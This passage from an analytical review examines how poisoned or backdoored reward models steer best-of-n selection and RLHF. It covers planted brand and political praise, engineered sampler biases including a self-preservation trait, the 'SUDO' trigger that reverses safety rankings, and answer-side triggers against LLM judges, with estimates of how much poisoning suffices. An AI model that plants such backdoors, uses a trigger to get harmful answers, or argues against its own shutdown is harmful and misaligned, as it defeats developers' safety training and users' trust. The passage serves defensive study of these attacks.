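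The high baseline on SHP probably contributes too. The clean model already gave PaLM 2's edits high scores, perhaps for reasons unrelated to Shell, and the sampler's answers may have lacked the features that raised those scores. A pairwise test on the sampler's own answers would have been a better predictor of what selection will do.

### The same candidates under a clean scorer

In another test, the team re-ranked the candidates from the poisoned samplers with a clean reward model. This is the closest thing in the study to a controlled test of selection, since only the reward model changes.

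The clean reward model seldom selected candidates that mentioned the name, both before retraining and after one round. The poisoned one scored those same candidates higher. Once most of the candidates mentioned the name, the clean reward model began to select them too. So the poisoned scores account for the early rise in outputs that mention the name, and a poisoned sampler alone would have led to far fewer.

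A clean reward model can only choose from the answers the sampler writes. After two rounds of training on HH-RLHF, the attack to promote Antifa had brought the mention rate to 98.1 percent. If that rate applies to all sampled answers and is the same for every prompt, a set of 32 candidates has only a 46 percent chance of containing at least one that doesn't mention Antifa (own arithmetic). In the other 54 percent of cases, even a perfect reward model would have to return an answer that does.

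But those late results understate how much a clean reward model can help. Best-of-Venom used the clean model only to re-rank finished candidates, after the poisoned model had picked all the data for the earlier rounds of training. If the clean model had picked that data, the sampler would probably never have become so saturated.

Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that developers should get the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the sampler's. Their test supports this for a trait unrelated to the qualities a clean reward model rewards. This precaution would protect less if the trait tended to appear in better answers, since *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that unbiased outside reward models still amplified such a bias.

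### Three rounds of retraining

The main experiment was three rounds of best-of-n training, with the poisoned reward model picking the answers. An attack counted as successful if the trait trended upward and reached at least 10 percent by the end.

By that rule, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Praise worked for all six names on HH-RLHF and for five of the six on SHP. Criticism worked for four names on HH-RLHF and three on SHP. The table below gives results for ten of the 24 attacks, in percent, counting only mentions in the intended tone.

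| Attack | Dataset | Before retraining | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of Pfizer | SHP | 29.8 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 | success |
| Praise of Coca-Cola | HH-RLHF | 7.9 | 55.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 | success |
| Praise of refugees | HH-RLHF | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 | success |
| Criticism of Shell | HH-RLHF | 1.5 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 52.2 | success |
| Criticism of Coca-Cola | HH-RLHF | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.2 | success |
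| Criticism of Pfizer | SHP | 9.7 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 | success |
| Praise of Coca-Cola | SHP | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 | failure |
| Criticism of Shell | SHP | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | failure |
| Criticism of Planned Parenthood | SHP | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | failure |
| Criticism of Pfizer | HH-RLHF | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | failure |

The trait became more common in the first round of all 24 attacks, and its frequency at least doubled in 16 of them. In later rounds, the frequency approached 100 percent in most of the praise attacks, but in three of the criticism attacks on SHP it fell from its first-round peak and ended below its starting point.

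Some of these results are borderline. Criticism of Pfizer on SHP counts as a success although it stopped growing after one round. Criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF barely passed the 10 percent threshold. PaLM 2, which judged the tone of each mention, agreed with human labels only 80 percent of the time on outputs from that group of attacks.

The most effective attacks were also crude. In one example, the SHP sampler from the attack promoting Pfizer was asked what size of breathing tube a polar bear would need. Before retraining, it suggested ordinary tube sizes. After one round, it recommended a tube made by Pfizer. After three, it brought up the company's vaccines and repeated the same sentence of praise three times. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would need the trait to appear only on relevant prompts, which Baumgärtner and colleagues left to later work.

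#### What the percentages count

The paper is inconsistent about what these figures measure. The chart's caption and the discussion refer to the top-ranked reply for each prompt. The full table's caption refers to the model's replies without mentioning ranking, and the threshold analysis treats the first column as a share of all sampled answers.

The difference matters for a system that selects replies but never retrains. If the figures count top-ranked replies, the first column shows that with selection alone, at n = 32, the selected replies praised Coca-Cola on 7.9 percent of HH-RLHF prompts. If they count all sampled answers, 7.9 percent is the base rate, and the paper doesn't report how often the selected replies praised Coca-Cola before retraining.

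The growth from one column to the next depends less on which reading is correct. On either reading, neighbouring columns are separated by one selection from 32 candidates and one round of fine-tuning, and only the order of the two steps differs. If fine-tuning makes the sampler produce a trait about as often as it appears in the training data, the rise from 7.9 to 55.5 percent is an estimate of how much one selection raises a base rate of 7.9 percent.

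The simple formula assumes that the bonus always wins and that all prompts are alike. Under those assumptions it gives 93 percent. For praise of refugees on HH-RLHF it gives 63 percent, compared with a measured 20.2 percent. Such shortfalls are expected when the bonus is finite and base rates vary between prompts.

The estimate depends on the assumption about fine-tuning, and the first fine-tuning is a reason for caution. About 2 percent of the answers in the HH-RLHF fine-tuning data praised Coca-Cola. If 7.9 percent of the resulting sampler's answers did too, the sampler did not simply copy the proportion in its data.

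#### Why repetition is so powerful

If fine-tuning copied the selected answers perfectly for every prompt, then after one round a typical answer from the sampler would score as high with the reward model as the best of 32 original answers. The second round would select the best of 32 of those, which is equivalent to the best of 1,024 originals. After three rounds, the sampler's typical answer would match the best of 32³, or 32,768, originals.

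In the same notation as before, the share after k rounds with a bonus that always wins is

1 − (1 − p)^(n^k)

A trait with a base rate of 1 percent would reach 27.5 percent after one round and more than 99.9 percent after two. Real fine-tuning copies less faithfully than the calculation assumes, and the measured growth is slower. But the calculation shows how a trait that starts at 3.1 percent can end up in nearly every answer with only 32 candidates per prompt.

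If more rounds act like a larger n, that also helps explain the failures. A trait would become less common than it was at the start because the candidates with the very highest reward scores tend to lack it. Selection would then work against the attacker, and each further round would make the trait rarer.

Other work supports the view that selection drives the growth. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own outputs does not typically amplify a trait. Without a scorer that favours the trait, the loop has no consistent direction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a scorer is added, repeated selection and retraining raise the expected reward while its variance collapses. The theorem applies to whichever reward is used for selection, so with a poisoned reward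 the model converges on the outputs that reward ranks highest.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests an attack without any selection among candidates. It applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, to HH-RLHF data in which 10 percent of the pairs favour a negative stance towards AI. After one pass through the data, the attack succeeded on 30 percent of held-out prompts with a Pythia model and 7 percent with a Qwen model, even though both models assigned the attacker's answer a higher probability than the other answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs.

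These numbers do not show which method is more vulnerable, because the models and the target differ from those in *Best-of-Venom*. But they show that a model can prefer the attacker's text whenever it is offered and still rarely write anything like it. That preference is enough for best-of-n selection to pick such text, as long as the sampler sometimes writes it.

### Two thresholds that do not hold up as rules

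Baumgärtner and colleagues found that, for an attack to succeed, the reward model has to prefer planted answers to the originally preferred ones in at least 82.8 percent of pairs. Every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned sampler produced the trait in more than 5.3 percent of its answers before retraining. Both measures correlated with the final share of poisoned answers.

The 5.3 percent figure holds in one direction only. Twelve of the 24 attacks started above it and all twelve succeeded. Of the twelve that started at or below it, six succeeded as well:

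| Attack that succeeded from a low start | Dataset | Start | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of refugees | HH-RLHF | 3.1% | 99.7% |
| Criticism of refugees | SHP | 3.0% | 16.4% |
| Criticism of Planned Parenthood | HH-RLHF | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Criticism of Antifa | HH-RLHF | 1.9% | 55.7% |
| Criticism of Shell | HH-RLHF | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| Criticism of Coca-Cola | HH-RLHF | 0.8% | 11.2% |

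In these experiments, a high base rate was enough for an attack to succeed, but it wasn't necessary. The 5.3 percent threshold comes from a single case, criticism of Shell on SHP, which started at exactly that rate and failed. A different set of names would have produced a different threshold.

Almost no attack succeeded when the reward model's accuracy was below the threshold of 82.8 percent. The exception, which the paper acknowledges, is criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, where accuracy was only 71.4 percent. But accuracy above the threshold did not guarantee success. For Shell on SHP, accuracy was 91.6 percent and the final share was only 3.0 percent.

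Both numbers also depend on when training stopped. After two rounds, criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF was at 4.1 percent, which would have counted as a failure. It was still rising after the third round, and Best-of-Venom suggests that weakly poisoned reward models might succeed with longer training.

This weakens one of the study's practical conclusions. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean sampler mentions the name in the right tone at least 5.3 percent of the time. Half of the attacks that started at or below that rate succeeded anyway. However, those samplers had been fine-tuned on planted answers, which may have considerably raised even these low starting rates. A clean sampler might praise refugees in far fewer than 3.1 percent of its answers to questions about pastry school.

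The team did not test a poisoned reward model with a clean sampler, which is the combination relevant to a developer who downloads a reward model and uses it to choose answers from an existing language model. Their re-ranking test instead paired a clean reward model with a poisoned sampler.

Measuring the effect of n would have taken less compute, because it requires no new answers. With 32 scored candidates for each prompt, one can draw random subsets of 2, 4, 8 or 16, take the top scorer in each, and count how often it has the trait.

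## Alignment tampering: measured growth from one to sixteen candidates

*Alignment Tampering*, by Dongyoon Hahm, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Kimin Lee, measures how the share of biased outputs grows between n = 1 and n = 16, whereas *Best-of-Venom* did not vary n. In the main experiments, nobody edits the comparisons. The bias comes from the sampler, which has learned to include it in good answers and leave it out of bad ones. Honest annotators prefer the good answers, so the bias appears far more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. The labels don't record why an answer was preferred, so a reward model trained on them learns to favour the bias along with the quality.

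Alignment tampering requires influence over the sampler's earlier training, whereas editing comparisons requires access to the preference data. An attacker who edits comparisons leaves false labels or planted text behind. A careful annotator would confirm nearly every label that alignment tampering produces, so a developer who audited the labels, or collected all of them in-house, would find nothing to remove.

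### Building the sampler

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on answers that GPT-4.1-mini had written to prompts from HH-RLHF. In the main case, the bias is the word "AI" and the trigger is the phrase "can you" in the prompt. For 5,120 prompts with the trigger, the training answers are accurate and safe and mention AI in every sentence after the first. For another 5,120 prompts with the trigger, the answers tell the user to do something harmful and don't mention AI. The last 5,120 prompts lack the trigger, and their answers are also harmful.

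The fine-tuned sampler then wrote four answers to each of a new set of prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. Only the preferred answer was biased in 41.2 percent of the resulting pairs, while only the rejected answer was biased in 0.1 percent. Twenty crowdworkers showed much the same preference when they each picked the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. The best answer was biased and the worst was not in 36.1 percent of usable cases, and the reverse was true in 1.3 percent.

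This contrast is extreme, since the annotators often chose between sound advice that keeps mentioning AI and instructions that could hurt someone. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether a sampler would develop such a pattern in ordinary training.

They repeated the procedure with nine other biases:

- propaganda for sexism (in the form of claims that women are superior), militarism and populism
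- promotion of Tesla, Nike and Coca-Cola
- self-preservation, resource acquisition and cognitive enhancement, which the paper groups as instrumental goals

The bias grew in all nine cases. It appeared only in the preferred answer in 32 to 43 percent of pairs, and only in the rejected answer in at most 1.5 percent. The instrumental goals are milder than they sound, apart from self-preservation, which means arguing against switching the model off. "Resource acquisition" means asking the user for more information or data, and "cognitive enhancement" means asking for feedback on an answer or how the user would approach the problem.

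The bias also grew when the team built the comparisons from the prompts of three other datasets. Hahm and colleagues attribute this to the trigger phrase, "can you", which occurs naturally in all three. That explanation looks incomplete. Only 4.1 percent of the prompts in UltraFeedback, one of the three, contain the phrase, yet in 30.3 percent of the pairs built from it, only the preferred answer showed the bias. Unless the team deliberately sampled more prompts with the phrase, most of that bias came from prompts without it.

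### Measured shares and the simple formula

In the main case, the share of returned answers with the bias rose from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 16. The simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, predicts 0.97 for n = 16.

Two other experiments have a full series of measurements. In one, the team left out the trigger training, so the Qwen sampler wrote biased answers about half the time regardless of the prompt. In the other, they repeated the main procedure with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size. The table shows the selected share in percent. The "varied prompts" columns are explained below.

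| n | Qwen without trigger, measured | Simple formula | Varied prompts | LLaMA, measured | Simple formula | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 70.2 | 65.0 | 38.6 | 42.8 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 81.6 | 91.1 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| 8 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 66.4 | 89.3 | 69.4 |
| 16 | 97.2 | over 99.9 | 97.0 | 78.2 | 98.9 | 80.8 |

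The simple formula's predictions are too high throughout. It assumes that a biased answer always outscores an unbiased one and that every prompt has the same base rate, and both assumptions could be wrong here.

The "varied prompts" columns are calculated with the first assumption but without the second (own arithmetic). The base rate can differ between prompts, following a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The measured shares at n = 1 and n = 2 determine the distribution's average and spread, and the other three values are predictions. The standard deviation is 23 percentage points for Qwen and 21 for LLaMA, and every prediction is within 3 points of the measured share.

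A good fit doesn't rule out imperfect scoring, which would also lower the curve. For the main case, the reward model's scores provide more direct evidence. Biased answers averaged 6.57 and unbiased ones −1.91, with an overall standard deviation of 3.89. Most of that spread comes from the gap between the two groups. The standard deviation within each group is about 2, so the group averages are more than four within-group standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a single biased candidate would beat 15 unbiased ones about 99 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

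So when a biased answer was available, selection almost always returned it. A selected share of 0.60 therefore means that about 40 percent of prompts produced no biased answer in 16 attempts. If every prompt had a base rate of 0.20, fewer than 3 percent would have produced none. We would expect this gap from a sampler trained to respond to a trigger phrase, because its base rate should be high on some prompts and very low on others.

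### How strong the link has to be

The team also varied how strongly bias was linked to quality. For the weak link, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the bad answers to mention AI and be very slightly better, so a harmful answer became only a little less harmful. For the negligible link, it wrote biased and unbiased answers of about the same middling quality.

| Link between bias and quality | Only preferred answer biased | Only rejected answer biased | Selected share, n = 1 to n = 16 |
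|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (main case) | 41.2% | 0.1% | 20% to 60% |
| Weak | 22.6% | 0.7% | 11.0% to 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.7% | 9.2% | no rise |

The weak link tripled the share of biased answers, although the simple formula would have predicted 84 percent at n = 16. A small advantage in quality can have this effect if annotators reliably notice it, because their labels are then the same as if the answer were much better, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives it a large lead in score. GPT-4.1 may judge such slight differences more consistently than a crowd of human annotators would. Noisier labels would have produced a smaller lead.

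In the negligible case, when answers were matched on their other qualities, the judge slightly preferred those that didn't bring up AI needlessly, so the labels weren't neutral but pushed against the bias. The result shows that selection doesn't amplify a trait merely because the sampler produces it often, but it doesn't establish what happens when the link is exactly zero.

### Reward models that score the keyword lower

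If the rise had occurred because the reward model learned to give higher scores to answers containing the word "AI", a reward model without that bias should have prevented it. Hahm and colleagues tested this with four outside reward models (Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM) that were not trained on the sampler's answers and that do well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

The team first checked four outside models for bias. GPT-4.1-mini wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, alike in content except that one answer in each pair kept mentioning AI. All four models usually scored the other answer higher. The team then used these models to select among the engineered sampler's answers, and the share of biased answers still rose with n.

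They also tried three methods for making reward models less sensitive to irrelevant features, this time training on the biased comparisons. InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal representation to keep what predicts the label and drop other information about the answer. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds comparisons in which the losing answers come from unrelated prompts, so that irrelevant features appear more evenly among winners and losers. None of these methods stopped bias from rising under best-of-n selection, and bias and answer quality rose almost identically with all three.

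The table shows how often the keyword version scored higher in the matched pairs, and how much higher the sampler's own biased answers scored on average than its unbiased ones. The second measurement is in units of the overall standard deviation, and we calculated it from the reported averages.

| Reward model | Keyword version scores higher in matched pairs | Lead of the sampler's biased answers |
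|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased comparisons | 76.9% | 2.2 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 2.3 |
| WARM | 96.8% | 2.2 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Reward (outside) | 24.2% | 2.0 |
| SARM (outside) | 13.8% | about 2 |
| URM (outside) | 12.9% | 2.0 |
| QRM (outside) | 30.3% | 1.3 |

The reward models' preference for the keyword ranges from 13 to 97 percent, but the biased answers' lead in score hardly changes. Even QRM, which gives them the smallest lead, scores them well above the unbiased ones. The difference in quality between the sampler's two kinds of answer drives selection here, and every competent reward model detects it.

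The scores of the reward model trained on the biased comparisons lead to the same conclusion. In the matched pairs, mentioning AI raised the score by 0.61 points on average. Among the sampler's own answers, the biased ones scored 8.48 points higher than the rest. If the matched pairs are a fair guide, the keyword itself accounted for about 7 percent of that gap. The curves over n in *Alignment Tampering* therefore mostly measure the effect of a correlated trait, and only to a small degree the effect of a poisoned score.

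Best-of-n selection passes on any trait that is more common among the highest-scoring candidates than among candidates in general, whether an attacker planted the connection between the trait and high scores, the sampler's training created it, or the reward model learned it by accident. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that many reward models systematically prefer longer or more richly formatted answers. Selecting with one of these models will tend to return more such answers, even without tampering.

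If a sampler's only good answers praise Pfizer, even a clean reward model can avoid the praise only by favoring a bad answer. Selecting the answer with praise may even be right for that user. Fixing the problem requires a sampler that can write a good answer without the bias.

### PPO and DPO

Both PPO and DPO pushed the biased share to 1.00 in the main case, compared with 0.60 for selection from 16 candidates. Weight updates from one prompt affect the answers to others, so they can spread the bias to prompts where the original sampler rarely showed it. They can also make the bias more intense. In one example from the PPO run, the answers change from harmful to helpful and safe, then end up mentioning AI excessively. The team used a very weak penalty for drifting from the original model (coefficient 0.001), and a stronger one might have slowed the change.

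With PPO, DPO and best-of-n selection, the model's win rate against a baseline rose along with the bias. Someone who tracked only the win rate would have seen steady improvement.

The robust reward models made more of a difference under PPO than under selection, but at a cost:

| Reward model used in PPO | Highest biased share | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.90 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
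| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

InfoRM and RRM limited the bias partly by learning less from the comparisons overall. Nearly all the good answers in the training data were biased, so the two methods also learned less about quality.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons had the same trade-off. The team took the best model from each round of PPO, had it answer 2,560 new prompts, added GPT-4.1's rankings to the preference data and started again from the original sampler. For three rounds the bias grew about as fast as before. By the fifth round, both answers were biased in 64.5 percent of pairs, up from 3.1 percent at the start. The reward model learns nothing about the bias from such pairs, because both answers have it. The bias and the win rate then grew much more slowly.

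### Looking for two kinds of answer

On a prompt that triggers it, an engineered sampler of this sort writes two distinct kinds of answer, one of which scores much higher. Hahm and colleagues used this pattern to test for such samplers. They drew 512 answers to each of 200 prompts, took the internal representation of each answer from Qwen2.5-7B, and looked for the direction that best separates the higher-scoring half from the lower-scoring half. They then checked whether the representations of held-out answers formed two separate peaks along that direction.

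The test flagged 50 of the 200 prompts for the engineered sampler and 2 for a comparison model fine-tuned on HH-RLHF. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the method can help identify an unknown trigger.

The test is much less reliable at sorting individual prompts. Only 44 percent of the prompts it flagged contained the trigger, and it found 56 percent of the prompts with the trigger. The paper reports a false positive rate of 56 percent, but that figure matches the share of flags that were false alarms. The usual false positive rate, the share of trigger-free prompts that the test flagged, is about 17 percent (own arithmetic). Drawing 512 answers per prompt also takes too much compute to do for every request, though it may be practical as an occasional audit of a new sampler.

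### Tampered comparisons with an ordinary sampler

All the curves so far come from samplers built to misbehave. *Alignment Tampering* also tests a biased reward model with an ordinary sampler, a combination missing from *Best-of-Venom*, but it uses PPO instead of best-of-n. The team fine-tuned the small models Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 ordinary conversations, then optimised them against reward models trained on comparisons from the engineered sampler. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers that mentioned AI had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 percent for Qwen and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent for Llama.

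These increases are real but far below the 1.00 that PPO reached with the engineered sampler. The biased comparisons do some harm on their own and much more when combined with a biased sampler.

To confirm that the ordinary models' answers had no link between the keyword and quality, the team selected among them with SARM, one of the outside reward models. The share that mentioned AI fell slightly between n = 4 and n = 16, from 15.6 to 13.4 percent for Qwen and from 17.6 to 14.8 percent for Llama. The check would be more convincing if it started at n = 1. The PPO runs began at 10.0 and 11.0 percent, so if the two measurements are comparable, selection with a clean reward model had already raised the share by n = 4.

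The paper does not clearly report a comparable result for best-of-n selection with a biased reward model and one of these ordinary samplers. The 0.61-point bonus, which is about 0.36 standard deviations in the matched pairs, can be used for a rough estimate. With normally distributed scores and a base rate of 10 percent, the bonus would raise the selected share to about 17 percent at n = 16 (own arithmetic). The true figure could be higher, because scores probably vary less among answers to a single prompt than among answers to 1,000 different prompts, which would make the bonus larger relative to the spread.

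One further test may come closer. The team mixed biased pairs into the original HH-RLHF comparisons at rates of 0, 3 and 5 percent, trained a reward model on each mixture and used it for selection. At 5 percent, the biased share grew with n about as much as it did with the fully tampered dataset. The account of this test doesn't identify the sampler. If it was the engineered one, the result is hard to reconcile with the outside reward models, which amplified the bias without any biased pairs. If it was an ordinary one, making 5 percent of the comparisons biased was enough to create a strong bonus.

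Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the missing combination for formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with about 70,000 comparisons, removed those with bold text or lists, and added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the format. Quality can't explain a preference learned from such pairs. The next table shows how often the resulting reward models scored the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer higher, counting ties as half.

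| Planted pairs, relative to the clean data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A rate of 0.14 percent is only about 100 pairs, and it was enough to turn near-indifference to lists into a clear preference.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then used these reward models to select among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already used bold text and lists often. The share of returned answers with either format rose with n, usually more with the tampered reward models than with the clean one. It rose even with the clean model, which had shown no preference for lists when everything else was equal. Measuring the effect of the planted pairs therefore requires both curves, because the rise under a tampered model includes any rise that selection would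 have caused without tampering.

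## Backdoored reward models: triggers in the prompt and triggers in the answer

The poisoned reward models described so far overrate the target trait wherever it appears. A backdoored reward model scores normally unless a trigger is present, usually a word or phrase that few people would write by chance. The trigger can be in the prompt or in an answer, and it affects selection differently in each case.

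A trigger in the prompt affects the output only if it changes how the candidates rank, because they all share the prompt and raising every score by the same amount leaves the winner unchanged. A trigger in the answer can affect the output only if at least one candidate contains it.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages and ends the prompt with the trigger "SUDO". The scores below are made up.

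| Candidate | No trigger | Trigger adds 3 to every score | Trigger reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses and suggests talking to the partner | 1.8 | 4.8 | −1.8 |
| B: refuses without explanation | 0.9 | 3.9 | −0.9 |
| C: gives vague hints | −0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| D: gives full instructions | −1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The system still returns A if the trigger raises every score by 3, but it returns D if the trigger reverses the order of the scores. If the sampler had produced only A and B, the reversal would merely have replaced a polite refusal with a curt one.

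Preference labels can teach a reward model to reverse its ranking of answers when the prompt contains the trigger, but not to raise every answer's score equally, because both answers in a training comparison follow the same prompt and an equal rise cancels out. An attacker who flips labels on prompts with the trigger therefore teaches the kind of error that affects which answer best-of-n selects.

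In the first example, a trigger in the answer could be the string "cf", which adds 2 points to the clean lunch score of any answer that contains it. If only "whatever the guests like" contains it, that answer rises from 0.3 to 2.3 and beats the iced tea at 2.1. The iced tea wins if none of the four answers contains "cf", and also if all four do, because they all get the same bonus. The attacker therefore needs a sampler that writes the trigger sometimes but not always. With 16 candidates and a bonus large enough that an answer with the trigger always beats one without it, selection increases the share of answers with the trigger most when the sampler writes it about 17 percent of the time, raising that share to 95 percent (own arithmetic).

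### A word that reverses the ranking

The best-known prompt trigger comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in "SUDO" and labels the more harmful of two answers as the better one. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to the prompts of random conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models from the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2.

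The table shows how often the answer that annotators had judged safer scored higher when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Poisoned share of comparisons | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73 and 77 percent at every poisoning rate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. With the trigger, the 7B model at 5 percent poisoning scored close to 26 percent, which is what a reward model with 74 percent accuracy would score if its ranking were completely reversed.

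In one place the paper gives the lowest rate as 0.05 percent, with 212 examples, which must be a misprint. The same passage gives 10 percent as 4,253 examples, so the dataset has about 42,500, and 212 is 0.5 percent of that.

Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, gave results similar to those for "SUDO". Carefully choosing which examples to poison did not help the attack much. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the most harmful conversations, accuracy at the 0.5 percent rate fell to 49.1 percent, a smaller drop than when they poisoned random ones.

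### Ten times as much poison for PPO

Rando and Tramèr then used the 7B reward models to train chat models with PPO. They gave each chat model 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model, leaving the trigger out of its input. The backdoor appeared in the chat models only when at least 5 percent of the comparisons were poisoned. That is about 2,100 examples, ten times the number that lowered the reward model's accuracy with the trigger present to below 50 percent.

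Weaker corruption of the reward model explains only part of the gap. The 7B reward model's triggered accuracy was nearly the same at 4 percent poisoning (30.4 percent) as at 5 percent (28.2 percent), yet only the model with 5 percent poisoning passed the backdoor on in a standard run.

PPO's training prompts also have to include the trigger. The experiment used the same prompts for PPO as for the reward model, so at 0.5 percent poisoning only one prompt in 200 contained "SUDO", and the reward on the other 199 favored harmless answers. A higher poisoning rate both strengthens the reward model's error and gives PPO more prompts on which harmful answers score high, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

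At 3 percent poisoning, the attack succeeded when PPO passed through the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5 percent. It also succeeded at 3 percent when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics.

These thresholds come from one set-up. PPO can also spread a bias further than selection does, as it did in *Alignment Tampering*, where both started from a sampler that already produced biased answers.

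### The inference for selection

Best-of-n selection can act on the backdoor without first learning it. If the user's prompt contains the trigger, the corrupted ranking applies to the first set of candidates, provided at least one is harmful. The 0.5 percent reward model, with 212 planted examples, could therefore already affect outputs.

This is an inference, since neither Rando and Tramèr nor the later studies discussed here report a test in which a backdoored reward model selects among sampled answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) repeats Rando and Tramèr's recipe at 5 percent poisoning as a comparison for another attack, but again uses the reward model to train with PPO.

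The pairwise accuracies give a rough estimate of how often best-of-16 selection would return a harmful candidate, assuming normal scores with equal variance, as before, and one harmful candidate among the 16. With the trigger in the prompt, selection with the 7B reward model would return the harmful candidate 1 percent of the time without poisoning, 10 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, and 22 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent (own arithmetic). A random pick would return it 6 percent of the time.

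These figures may be too low for blatantly harmful answers, because many of the test pairs are probably close calls. Annotators often disagree about such conversations. As the poisoning rate rose, the reversal became especially clear on the pairs the reward model had originally been most confident about.

A sampler that nearly always refuses would still limit the damage. Rando and Tramèr found that adding "SUDO" to prompts did not make an unpoisoned model's answers more harmful, so the trigger would not raise the sampler's own rate of harmful answers. If 1 percent of the sampler's answers are harmful, selection from 16 with the unpoisoned reward model would reduce that share to about 0.16 percent. With the 10 percent reward model and the trigger, selection would instead raise it to about 3.5 percent. A user who knew the trigger could submit the prompt repeatedly, and twenty tries would give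 about an even chance of at least one harmful answer.

### The reversal extends to factual answers

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on 10 percent poisoned data and released. The paper's experiment inserted "SUDO" just before the assistant's final turn in pairs that the model had ranked correctly, without changing the answers. The trigger reversed the preference in 92.5 percent of these pairs from HH-RLHF and 96.9 percent of those from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods.

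On HH-RLHF, the trigger seems to reverse the reward model's wrong rankings as well as its correct ones. The model ranked 73.9 percent of pairs correctly without the trigger, and 7.5 percent of those, or about 5.5 percent of all pairs, were still ranked correctly with it. Rando and Tramèr measured a triggered accuracy of 27.2 percent. If the two test sets are comparable, most of the correct rankings under the trigger must come from pairs the model had ranked wrongly without it, about 83 percent of which would have flipped (own arithmetic). When the trigger reverses this many rankings, best-of-n selection comes close to returning the worst of the n candidates, and drawing more candidates makes the output worse.

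The TruthfulQA result suggests that the damage could be greater for ordinary questions than for harmful requests. A safety-trained sampler may rarely write instructions for a crime, but most samplers make factual mistakes. If a sampler gets a question wrong one time in ten, 81 percent of sets of 16 answers will contain at least one wrong answer, which a reversed ranking could then favor.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the test paired a truthful answer from the dataset with a false one written by a Llama model. The trigger may have less effect when all the candidates come from one model and have a similar style.

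The trigger's strength is notable because ordinary reward models can be insensitive to small but meaningful changes in a prompt. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired similar questions that have different answers, such as one about the primary colors in additive color models and another about subtractive ones. Given one question and both answers, reward models based on LLaMA-7B scored the right answer higher only 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 82.8 percent for people. A few hundred flipped labels can thus give a meaningless word more influence over the ranking than the words that determine a question's meaning.

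### Triggers inside the answer

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) put triggers in answers instead. They attacked a language model used as a judge, which reads an answer and writes a score from 1 to 5. The judge was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on scored answers, 10 percent of which were poisoned. The triggers were the rare string "cf", a particular writing style and a sentence structure. The team also trained the model under evaluation, a version of Llama-3-8B, to include the trigger in every answer.

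The table shows the average score of this model's triggered answers to 80 prompts, before and after the team poisoned the judge.

| What the attacker controls in the judge's data | "cf" | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 to 2.33 | 1.55 to 1.24 | 1.39 to 1.34 |
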